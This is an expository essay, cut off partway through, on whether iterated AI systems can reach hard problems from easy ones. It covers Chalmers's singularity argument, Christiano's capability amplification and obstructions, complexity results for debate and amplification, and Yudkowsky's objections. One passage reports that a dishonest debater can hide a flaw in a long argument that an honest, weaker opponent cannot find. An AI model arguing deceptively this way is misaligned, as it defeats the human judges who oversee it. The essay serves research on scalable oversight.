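# Reachability arguments about recursive self-improvement: whether iterated AI systems can get from easy problems to hard ones

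## What it means to reach a hard problem from an easy one

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and each improvement makes the next round of improvement more effective. Much of the debate about it concerns when such a process would start and how fast it would run. A prior question is whether a model that can solve easy problems of some kind can lead to solutions to much harder ones if people run it many times, with later runs building on earlier ones. Progress might instead stop close to where it began. A reachability argument is an attempt to determine which abilities the starting system can reach through some chain of permitted steps, and what blocks the rest.

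The idea of recursive self-improvement predates any system that could attempt it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that it could design still better machines. In a 1999 mailing list message, Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a "seed AI" as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite it, then use the intelligence it gains to rewrite it again. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished systems that improve from systems that also become better at improving themselves. A program that speeds up other programs illustrates the difference. Run on its own code, it might gain 20% in speed on the first pass,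 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more.

### Three kinds of iterated use

People who speak of a model "improving itself" may have any of three practices in mind.

One way to reach a hard problem from an easy one is to split a task among many calls to a fixed model. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a small example in his 2016 essay *capability amplification*. A question-answering system replies "I don't know" when someone asks whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The person then asks it how one measures solubility, how much salt dissolves in a litre of water, and how much sugar does. The answers to the last two are 360 grams and 2 kilograms, so sugar is about six times as soluble. The system has not changed, but it has helped produce an answer it could not give on its own, although the person chose the sub-questions and made the comparison.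 *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into a million steps, and calls to a fixed model vote on each step until one answer leads by a set margin.

Another practice is to train a model on its own selected outputs. The model writes many solutions, a checker removes the wrong ones, and the developers train the model on the rest, then repeat the process. This gain lasts because it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

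Developers can also use a model to build its successor, by having it write the code, run the experiments and eventually choose the design of the next system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The big AI companies have automated part of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

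Most of the evidence on recursive self-improvement comes from practices other than AI systems doing AI research, which is the practice that worries or excites people most. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 recent papers and put 393 under improvement during deployment (a wider category than splitting), 340 under training on self-generated data or rewards, and only 139 under AI systems that do AI research.

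A limit on one practice does not necessarily limit the others, because each changes something different. Splitting a task among model calls leaves the weights alone, so a subtask that no call can do stays undone. Training on selected outputs changes the weights, but it starts from what the model already produces. A successor may have a new architecture, more computing power and data from new experiments, and a theorem about models that train only on their own text does not cover that case. Conversely, a chip shortage could delay successors for years without stopping people from splitting tasks among existing models.

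*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (Patel, 2026) gives an example. The task was a family of arithmetic puzzles with symbols in place of digits and a hidden operation. A search program that Patel wrote solves 71% of them. Patel then tried to teach a 30-billion-parameter model to carry out the same search in its written reasoning, using eleven designs for the worked solutions, reinforcement learning, and training on the model's own successes. Accuracy stayed between 1% and 7%. The model did the arithmetic correctly on at least 97% of lines, but it could not keep track of a search that involved backing out of dead ends while writing from left to right. When Patel revealed the key to the symbols, which removed the need to search, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%.

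So training on written-out searches stopped helping beyond a certain point, for models from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. Other methods could still solve the puzzles. Patel wrote an ordinary program that could solve most of them, and the winner of the competition that set them trained a model to memorise a rival entrant's catalogue of 4,205 candidate patterns and check them one by one. The model devised neither method, so it remains doubtful that it would have found them unaided.

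### Reachability and its four questions

Computer scientists describe problems like this with a graph, a set of states connected by arrows that each represent a permitted step. A goal is reachable from a starting state if a chain of arrows leads from that state to the goal.

The fifteen puzzle, with its numbered tiles in a four-by-four frame, is a familiar example. Sliding the tiles can reach exactly half of all arrangements, because a certain parity, odd or even, never changes when a tile slides, and the other half have the wrong parity. Lifting out two tiles and swapping them would reach the other half, but the rules forbid that step. "Unreachable" therefore always means unreachable by a particular set of steps, and a good deal of disagreement about AI comes from people having different steps in mind.

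For an AI system, what counts as a state depends on the method. When people split a task into parts, the state is the work done so far. When they train a model on its own outputs, the state is the model, and each round of training is a step. When a system builds its successor, the state is the whole system, including its tools and data. In Christiano's version, the states are policies, or rules for what a system does in each situation, and he asks which policies repeated strengthening can reach.

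Four questions about such a graph tend to run together in argument:

1. Does a path exist?
2. Can the system find it?
3. What does finding it cost?
4. Can the system tell that it has arrived?

Suppose a theorem's shortest formal proof is 3,000 characters long, in an alphabet of 50 symbols. A path to the proof exists, since anyone can write it down one character at a time. A very simple program can find it by listing every string in order of length and passing each to a proof checker until the checker accepts one. The only difficulty is the amount of computation, because there are about 10^5097 strings of that length. Some formal models of self-improvement count this computation, and others leave it out.

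The source code of a better AI researcher is a string of characters, just as a proof is, so the same simple program that reaches the proof will eventually reach the code too. But we have nothing like a proof checker to recognize it. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove results about both reaching and recognizing improvements. In their formal setting, a program with a complete description of itself has the full range of self-modifications available to it, but whether a modification is an improvement is undecidable in general. This only rules out a single procedure that is right in every case, and good verdicts may still be possible in a great many particular cases.

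### What landmarks do to a search

If each step offers 10 choices and only one sequence of 12 steps reaches the goal, a blind search has 10^12 possible sequences to try. At a thousand tries a second, trying them all takes about 32 years.

Suppose the same lock has a fault that makes it click when the first three dials are right, again when the first six are, and again at nine. The clicks are landmarks that divide the path into four stretches of three steps, each with 10^3 possibilities. The searcher can finish one stretch before starting the next, so the numbers of possibilities add instead of multiplying. The total is about 4 × 10^3 tries, which take about four seconds.

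The debate over easy and hard problems depends almost entirely on who or what supplies the landmarks between them, and who or what recognises them. In a lock with twelve ten-digit dials, the landmarks are clicks that signal a correct dial. If the lock never clicks, the searcher has 10^12 sequences to try, even after setting some dials correctly. The spacing of the clicks also matters. If only the first three dials click, the searcher has no help with the other nine and still has 10^9 sequences to try.

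Landmarks can be useful even if their source is unreliable. Suppose a planner proposes sets of three landmarks, most of the sets are wrong, and testing each one takes at most 4,000 tries. If the planner proposes a million wrong sets before the right one, the search takes at most about 4 × 10^9 tries, still 250 times fewer than blind search. But there are 10^9 possible sets, and a planner that picks among them at random does no better than blind search. The amount of judgement needed to make a hard problem tractable is somewhere between that of these two planners, and it may come from a person, a textbook, a graded series of exercises or the model's own training.

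No general method can make this judgement with little computation. In research on automated planning, "landmark" has a stricter sense, meaning a fact that must hold at some point on every path to the goal. To put block C on top of block A, a robot arm must at some moment hold C, and before that nothing may be resting on C. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2011) notes that deciding whether a given fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Planning is also PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case finding the landmarks is as hard as solving the problem they were meant to make easier. The worst case is not typical, though, and the paper still organises its search around landmarks.

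### Verifiers, base models and pass@k

A verifier is whatever judges an answer right or wrong, such as a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another model. Verifiers differ greatly in reliability. Chen and colleagues use the word only for checkers that are guaranteed to be sound, and call the others judges. In the work they surveyed, self-improvement was strongest where the checking was strongest.

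A base model has had its initial training on text but has not yet been trained by reward. In training by reward, the model attempts problems whose answers a verifier can check, and the developers adjust it to make the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, grants that this training explains much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, but doubts that it carries over to the other abilities a model would need to improve itself. That doubt raises the factual question of whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more often.

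The usual instrument for telling these apart is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@256 of 92%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses pass@k to compare a base model with its reward-trained version, because average performance hides what a model can do on a good attempt. The paper counts a problem as within a model's scope if any of the k attempts is correct.

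Since p differs from problem to problem, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines the score for a whole test as the average of the formula over the problems. Because of this averaging, training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, so its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is nearly 100%. If training by reward lifts one problem to 90% and drops the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, calls pass@1 reliability and pass@k coverage. In its terms, a method sharpens the model if it raises reliability but lowers coverage, and expands the model if it raises both.

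In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The result is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate requires n to be at least k, so estimates for large k require many attempts.

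Pass@k has several limitations. It credits a model with any correct attempt, even if neither the model nor its user could have told that attempt from the wrong ones. It also counts lucky guesses. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a pass@1024 of 64%. And it measures separate attempts at a whole problem, which is only one way to use a model repeatedly. A random guesser at the twelve-dial lock has a pass@4000 of about 4 in a billion, but if it keeps the dials that each click confirms, it opens the lock in about 4,000 tries on average. A low pass@k is therefore weaker evidence about what a model can reach by splitting a problem than about what it can reach by sampling.

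### Three views

Writers hold roughly three views. Some, including Christiano, think iteration can go very far, because many modest gains may lead to abilities that no single step could have produced. Others think it stops near the abilities already in the starting system, because selection strengthens what a model already does, and a loop without outside information stops improving or gets worse. A third group thinks proofs of reachability settle little either way, because it is easy to show that a path exists but much harder to say whether a real system would find it, what resources that would take, and how anyone would know.

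## The view that iteration can go very far

Good's argument, that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines, is only a few sentences long and leaves several assumptions unstated. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to spell them out. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step assumes there are no "defeaters", his term for anything that keeps a system from using a capacity it has, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build.

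### From AI to AI++

Chalmers bases the step from AI to AI+ on extendible methods, which are methods that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. His example of a method that is not extendible is biological reproduction, since getting better at reproducing doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a human brain into a computer neuron by neuron is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent. But developers can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution. If one of those produces AI, Chalmers expects AI+ within decades, a step that needs only a small extension of the method.

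The step from AI+ to AI++ needs a long series of improvements. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is the system that created it, and δ is the gap in intelligence between them. Chalmers wants to show that AI₁ can build an AI₂ that is better by at least δ, that AI₂ can build an AI₃ in the same way, and so on. He relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If AI₀ could build a system δ better than itself, then AI₁, which is δ better than AI₀, can also build a system at least δ better than itself, and the same follows for each later system by mathematical induction.

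How far iteration can go depends almost entirely on that thesis. Suppose AI++ requires a hundredfold increase on some scale of intelligence. If every generation is 10% better than the last, the chain reaches AI++ in 49 generations. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chain never rises more than 22% above its start. Both chains begin with the same 10% step, so one successful round of self-improvement is weak evidence about how far later rounds will go.

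Chalmers grants that "intelligence" may not name a single measurable thing, and he gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on it. This version uses a capacity G, such as programming ability, and G′, the highest level of G that a system can give to something it builds. G is self-amplifying if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if each later increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′. H is a capacity that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning. If G is self-amplifying and a large enough rise in G always brings a rise in H, then both will reach very high levels, unless there are defeaters. The link between G and H can be indirect. In one of Chalmers's examples, a better designer may be no happier than a worse one but may be better at designing happy systems.

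The conditions need to hold for only one type of system, and only for as many generations as the goal requires. The chain could also start well below human level if some weak system could design slightly better ones, though Chalmers thinks people are the clearest case of a system that could start it.

A claim about reachability is also weaker than the usual claim about the singularity. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique, splits that claim into three parts: a quantity such as general intelligence, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting break in human history. Reachability does not require acceleration, since a chain of 49 generations that took a decade each would still reach AI++.

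### The obstacles that Chalmers lists

Chalmers calls the obstacle closest to this report's subject "failure of takeoff". On this hypothesis, more intelligent systems are possible, but people are not at a point from which they can build one. He also considers that people may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, but finds this unlikely because evolution would have had to stop there by coincidence. Returns may also diminish, which he considers the most serious of these structural obstacles. A capacity might amplify itself without improving anything else of interest. Systems that could build better successors might also lack the motivation to do so, or others might prevent them. He thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle to stop the process.

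Chalmers answers the objection about failure of takeoff by pointing out that people already know how to simulate physical systems and improve programs. A process that moves through the space of possible minds only by small improvements can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse. He thinks this is less likely in a space with an enormous number of dimensions, because there are so many ways out. Designers can also see a promising region some distance away and go straight to it, which he calls "hill-leaping". He concedes that some regions may be out of reach by either method.

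The argument depends heavily on hill-leaping, but Chalmers says little about how it works. A designer who leaps has to judge from a distance that a region is promising, which is the same kind of judgement that picks useful landmarks in a search. More dimensions make it more likely that a path exists, but they also multiply the wrong turns, so the path may be harder to find.

The journal that published the article also ran 26 commentaries, and Chalmers answered them in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever-smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions set a minimum size for each improvement, so McDermott would have to dispute the proportionality thesis. Selmer Bringsjord had argued that AI++ is out of reach because no ordinary computer can create a machine more powerful than a Turing machine,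 the standard mathematical model of a computer. Chalmers answered that if people are Turing-level systems, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same computational class, so systems within that class can evidently differ greatly in intelligence.

Chalmers was disappointed that none of the commentators had examined the proportionality thesis, since he thought the argument might largely depend on it. He did report a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. If people could train a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train still better teachers, leading to a teaching explosion, which nobody expects. A teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can do. A defender of Chalmers can reply that AI designers may change the learner as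 well as the lessons, but the parody shows that the thesis is an empirical claim that can fail in a familiar case.

### The argument from childhood

In *AI self-improvement is possible*, the pseudonymous writer bhauth (2023) argues that people are already a working example of bootstrapping, which they go through as they grow up. bhauth is responding to an objection, associated with the economist Robin Hanson, that people and institutions have long used their intelligence to improve themselves and none has become ultra-intelligent, so returns must diminish. bhauth answers that the biological changes between early apes and people were much smaller than those between early mammals and early apes but brought a larger gain in intelligence, so returns do not seem to be diminishing, at least around the human level.

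bhauth also draws on the length of human childhood. People take longer to reach adulthood than any other animal, which is a large evolutionary disadvantage. Horses grow larger in less time, so bhauth concludes that the brain needs the extra years. Deeper neural networks don't seem to be the reason, because they would be slower to react, and human reaction times resemble those of other animals of similar size. Nor does a better network learning in the ordinary way, because it should be ahead early on, as gifted children tend to be, and human children learn to walk later than most animals. bhauth thinks the remaining explanation is that parts of the brain build and train other parts. For example, a person who learns a new game by pretending that it is a familiar one may be copying an existing skill and then adjusting the copy.

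If so, a system can get from below human level to human level by improving itself, and a machine could do it faster. Electrical signals travel about a million times as fast in wires as in most nerve fibres, and twenty years divided by a million is about ten minutes. bhauth estimates between five minutes and a day for a system that can do all its processing in parallel.

This is an argument by elimination, and a reader suggested an explanation that it had not ruled out. Human children may develop slowly because they are born early, since a baby born with more than half of its adult brain size would need another three months in the womb, and the birth could kill the mother. Children also have parents, language and schools, so even if parts of their brains do train other parts, they are not improving on their own resources alone. The process also levels off in adults, which makes it harder to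 use as evidence about what lies beyond human level.

### Christiano's definition of reachability

In Chalmers's chain, a designer creates its successor, while in Christiano's, many copies of one system work together on a problem and then serve as the model for a better system. Christiano was looking for a way to specify how a powerful AI should behave, but his essay also contains the most exact definition of reachability in this debate.

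Let A be a policy. Its amplification, A⁺, is whatever people can do within a time limit by using A and any other tools. In the example of salt and sugar, A is the system that replies "I don't know", and A⁺ is the whole arrangement that answers "about six times". Christiano imagines that A takes a second to run and that A⁺ has a day. A⁺ may waste a huge amount of computation, because it only has to be better than A.

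He also sketches ways for the copies to cooperate. In the simplest, one copy of A thinks about a question and writes a hint for another copy, which then answers. In more complex versions, a leader asks other copies questions, those copies can ask further copies, and all of them can use a shared memory and run programs on it.

Now let 𝒜 be the class of policies that people can run efficiently, such as those that a ten-layer neural network can carry out. Write A ⪰ B if people would be at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. C is reachable from A if either of these holds:

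- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- there is some B in 𝒜 such that B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B.

The requirement that B be in 𝒜 keeps the running time manageable. If A⁺ takes a day to answer a question, amplifying it by calling it 86,400 times in a row, once for each second in a day, takes about 237 years. Another round takes about 20 million years. Christiano's plan is to train a fast policy to do what the slow one does, amplify the fast policy, and repeat. The chain starts from the trivial policy ∅, which does nothing, so ∅⁺ is whatever people can do from scratch in a day. Ideally, every policy in 𝒜 would be reachable from there.

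An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower group and an upper group such that amplifying a member of the lower group never yields a policy at least as good as any member of the upper. C is unreachable from A exactly when some obstruction has A in its lower group and C in its upper group. If there is such an obstruction, no chain can cross it. Conversely, if C is not reachable from A, then A and everything reachable from A form the lower group of an obstruction, and the rest of 𝒜 forms the upper group. No amplification can lead from this lower group to the upper, because its result would then be reachable from A and already belong to the lower group.

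Suppose there are six policies, numbered 0 to 5 from worst to best, and that amplification raises any policy below 5 by one level, except policy 2, which it leaves unchanged. A chain that starts at 0 reaches 1 and then 2, where it stops. Policies 0, 1 and 2 form the lower group of an obstruction, and 3, 4 and 5 form the upper. A chain that starts at 3 would reach 5 in two steps. The obstruction depends on the amplification method, since a method that took policy 1 straight to 3 would remove it.

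That last case shows why the definition takes an unusual form. Readers of the essay pointed out that it lets a chain go downwards, since each policy need only be no better than the amplification of the one before. Reachability is thus the transitive closure of the relation "A⁺ ⪰ C", meaning that C is reachable from A if a series of such links connects them. A simpler definition would call C reachable if amplifying A repeatedly eventually produced a policy at least as good as C. Suppose policy 2 still amplifies only to 2, but policy 1 amplifies to 3. Under the simpler definition, policy 1 is reachable from 2 because it is worse, and 3 is reachable from 1, yet 3 is not reachable from 2. No obstruction explains this failure either. Whether policy 1 is placed in the lower group with 2 or the upper group with 3, an amplification leads from the lower group to the upper, from 1 to 3 in the first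 case and from 2 to 1 in the second.

Christiano's definition avoids this problem by allowing the step from 2 down to 1, but it covers only whether a path exists, not how anyone would know to take that step. One reader objected that a worse policy may amplify better than a good one, and that there may be an enormous number of worse policies to choose from.

### The limit policy and two hard cases

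Let H be a person who works for one day with any tools other than A. The policy ∅⁺ is a procedure that uses H. Amplifying it again gives a procedure that uses H and ∅⁺, which amounts to many uses of H. The same is true after any number of rounds. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence approaches a limit, which Christiano calls Ω. No computer could run Ω, but its description is short, and anything that Ω cannot do is unreachable. How far amplification can go therefore depends on what an unlimited number of copies of one person, each with only a day, could achieve by organising their work.

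Christiano describes a case where iteration provably cannot reach everything. Suppose his brain contained a random function that assigned 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to find the value for a string was to read it to him at one bit per second. An amplification procedure that lasts N seconds can learn the values only for strings of up to N bits, so a one-day procedure cannot learn the value for a string of 86,401 bits. Repeating the procedure does not help, because each round's output depends only on the values for the shorter strings. Christiano would not mind losing random bits, since other random bits would do as well, but he would mind losing information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without that information might lose out to one that had it.

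In Christiano's other case, the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity, and H has never encountered calculus. A day may be too short for anyone to learn the theory from that starting point, so the copies of H might have to write an accurate book with their understanding spread across the group, and no single copy understanding the subject. Christiano writes that this sounds like a hard problem, and he does not offer a solution. Yudkowsky has since disputed that many limited agents can combine into a capable one in this way.

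The random function is a proved obstruction, though an artificial one. Nobody has proved that the textbook is out of reach, but the obvious ways to divide the work all seem to need someone who understands the whole. Christiano was fairly optimistic about amplification because it starts from a policy that is already almost good enough and has far more time to work with. But he also wrote that it looked less tractable than his other research problems, and that it might contain the hardest part of building an AI that does the right thing.

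### What complexity theory adds

Several researchers have looked for firmer support in computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE, which includes planning, contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time, and EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. Each class contains the ones before it, and computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is far larger than P.

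*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) studies a contest in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Its theoretical analysis replaces the person with a polynomial-time algorithm and puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. On its own, such an algorithm can solve the problems in P. It can solve those in NP by judging one model's answer, and those in PSPACE by judging a debate with polynomially many turns, if both sides play perfectly. In theory, amplification should also reach PSPACE, because recursion to polynomial depth can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

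A quantified Boolean formula shows how the recursion works. It is a statement about true-or-false variables, each introduced by "for every" or "there is". For example, "for every x there is a y that differs from x" is true, while "there is a y that differs from every x" is false. Deciding whether such a formula is true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

A person given a formula with 30 variables can set the first variable to true and hand the remaining 29-variable formula to a copy of themselves, then do the same with the variable set to false. If the formula introduces the variable with "there is", it is true when at least one copy reports "true", and if it uses "for every", both copies must report "true". Each copy treats its own formula in the same way. At depth 30 every variable has a value, and the last copy only has to check one combination of values. No copy does anything difficult,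 but there are 2^30 combinations, or about a billion. At one second each, the checks take 34 years. They take about 37 billion years with 60 variables.

In a debate, the judge has much less to do. One debater chooses values for the "there is" variables and the other for the "for every" variables, and after 30 choices the judge checks a single combination. If both play perfectly, the first debater wins when the formula is true and the second wins when it is false. But to play perfectly, a debater must know before the first choice which half of a billion combinations to steer towards, so the debaters have to do the searching that the judge avoids.

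Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) applied this kind of analysis to other ways of training AI with human help. Hubinger assumed a person who can solve any problem in P, a model of unlimited strength, and training that makes the model optimal. For amplification, he used a strategy in which the person carries out one step of a computer program and passes the program's updated memory to the model. An optimal model gives the answer the person would give with the model's help, so it must get every later step right. This reaches PSPACE, because a person working in polynomial time can only read and write a memory of polynomial size.

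A reader then sketched a way to reach EXP, and Hubinger published a full proof. A program that runs for exponentially many steps may use more memory than anyone could write down, but a question about one memory cell at one step is short, since even a step number as large as 2^1000 has only 302 digits. To find what a cell contained at step t, a person needs the answers to a few questions about step t − 1, and these questions lead back to step 0, where the answer is obvious. Hubinger also showed that if people and models can pass each other pointers to texts of any length, amplification covers every problem that a computer program can decide.

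| Arrangement | Problems it is known to cover |
|---|---|
| A model imitates the person | P |
| The person judges one model's answer | NP |
| Two models debate | PSPACE |
| Amplification with messages of polynomial length | EXP |
| Amplification with pointers | All decidable problems |

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives a similar result without a human judge. It analyses a language model that can call itself on a subtask. Each call starts from a clean context and returns only its answer. The paper proves that such a model can carry out a computation of T steps while each call holds only the problem and a number of further tokens (the units of text that a model reads) proportional to log T. A model that keeps all its reasoning in one sequence and summarises as it goes cannot do this, however it summarises. The result supports the optimistic view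 on one point, by showing that a small working memory need not limit the size of the problem.

Yang and colleagues note that the chain of calls may have to be exponentially deep, and that a model without stored answers may repeat the same calls many times. If each question led to only two questions about the previous step, a program that ran for 100 steps would take about 10^30 calls. There are only about 20,000 different questions about such a program, so storing the answers would avoid nearly all of these calls, but the basic model doesn't store them. The theorem is also about what some suitable model could do, and training may not find that model.

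### Objections to the complexity results

Irving and colleagues call their results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They ran a small experiment in which two systems competed to convince a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. This shows that competition can help a weak judge, although the task is far easier than the ones in the theorem.

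Readers of Hubinger's post argued that a proof about optimal models does not directly apply to any real one. An optimal model would solve problems outside P, so if no physical machine can solve those problems at any useful size, nobody can build an optimal model. Hubinger broadly agreed and said that one needs guarantees that hold for models short of the optimum. The proofs therefore describe the end of a chain of iterated systems but do not establish that training can reach it.

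Another objection is that complexity classes measure the wrong kind of difficulty. They describe how the required computing resources grow as problems get larger, whereas people have fixed limits. One reader remarked that he could solve small logic puzzles of a type that is hard in general, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, which complexity theory classes as easy. Another pointed out that a program that prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, so its complexity doesn't reflect the more than three centuries mathematicians took to find the proof. Chalmers's answer to Bringsjord also applies here. If mice and Einstein can belong to the same computational class, then being in a large class is poor evidence of being able to do what Einstein did.

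The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single powerful system can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem by answering the judge's questions. The proof turns logic into arithmetic, so that "x and y" becomes x times y, and then lets the judge test the formula at values other than 0 and 1. This method requires the judge to see the whole formula, so it breaks down if part of the formula is a human judge's opinion. Nobody can say how convincing an argument would be if one of its premises had the truth value 7. Computer scientists call such a component an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. When IP and PSPACE are both given access to a random oracle, a single system provably can't convince the judge of the answer to every PSPACE problem.

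This objection does not defeat debate, because debate's proof only tests ordinary combinations of true and false and so still works with a black box in the formula. But the proof assumes two opponents who have completely opposed interests and both play perfectly, which is hard to achieve in practice. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) found that a dishonest debater can build a long argument containing a flaw that an honest opponent of limited power cannot find. The honest debater then loses even though it knows the conclusion is wrong.

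Later work has tried to replace the unlimited debaters with realistic ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) objects that the original framework let an honest debater simulate AI systems for exponentially many steps, and requires an efficient honest strategy instead. The number of human judgements can then stay constant however long the original computation was, and the honest side does at most a logarithmic factor more work than that computation took (Brown-Cohen and Irving, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*). *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial remedy for hidden flaws, which depends on assumptions about how stable the argument is under small changes in the debaters' estimates. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues,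 2026) measures the judge's effort as the smallest number of bits of a debate that the judge must read to decide it correctly.

These refinements make debate a more practical way to check answers, but they give less support to the claim that iteration finds new ones. Even when an honest debater has to do only slightly more work than the original computation, it must still be able to do that computation.

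## The view that iteration stops near where it starts

Christiano's plan requires agents that each have only a day to do work together that none of them could do alone. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. Other sceptics have since argued that people rarely reach a new technology by making small changes to an old one, and that a model trained on human writing has nobody better than people to learn from.

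### One-day agents and Hessian-free optimization

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that such a system couldn't get past. Yudkowsky chose the invention of Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training follows the slope of the error with respect to each weight. A method that also uses the curvature can take better steps, but the table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights needs a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization needs only the product of the table with one direction at a time. A program can estimate that product by comparing the slopes at two nearby points, without ever storing the table.

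Yudkowsky wanted an example with no everyday analogy. One can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use this method in a design. He thought that even if one existed, such a person would be very unlikely to come up with it.

Each of his imagined agents is clever but lasts only a day. It starts out knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening. The agents can leave notes for each other, but notes on calculus help only an agent that can get from arithmetic to calculus in a day and still have time to add something. An agent could apply a rule from the notes without understanding it, but deciding which rule to try next seems to require understanding the subject.

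Yudkowsky ruled out one way around this, in which the agents carry out a computer program by hand, each doing one step, and the program is an AI that understands calculus. The complexity results for amplification rely on a similar arrangement, but there the agents already have the program, whereas Yudkowsky's agents would have to find it first. Writing an AI that can invent Hessian-free optimization looks harder than inventing the method directly.

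The one-day limit is part of the problem. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would ease the difficulty somewhat, though he thought things could still go wrong. Christiano's method allowed only a day because training needs many examples of people's work, and nobody could collect enough if each took a month. Yudkowsky also understood that the first agents would in practice be less able than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

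Christiano thought they disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work". To settle this, he wanted them to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test whether a system of limited agents could do them. He didn't offer to test Hessian-free optimization, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, mentions two systems, AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, that have sped up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. These successes don't settle whether iterated systems can get from easy problems to hard ones, because the language models behind them learned calculus from their training text before they started. A fair test would use agents that know only arithmetic and would limit how much each can learn before handing over to the next.

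### Two ways to improve at Go

Yudkowsky's other example is a neural network that plays Go and chooses somewhat better moves the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 passes. They run the first network from there for another 200 passes, train the second network to jump to the new state, and so on. Yudkowsky stipulates that running the original network for longer does not improve its play without limit, so the scheme can't produce a player of unlimited strength either.

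If every 100 passes close half of the remaining gap between the network's current play and the best it will ever reach, it closes half of the original gap after 100 passes, seven-eighths after 300 and over 99% after 700. The second network reaches each of these points sooner, but the limit is the same. No outside signal identifies which of the network's evaluations of a position are wrong, so it can settle on a wrong evaluation and keep it.

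Christiano had offered AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model of how amplification could work. AlphaGo's network picks out promising moves, and a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores those moves and the likely replies to find which tend to lead to wins. The move the search selects is usually better than the network's first choice. Developers can then train the network to pick that move without a search, which gives the next search a better starting point.

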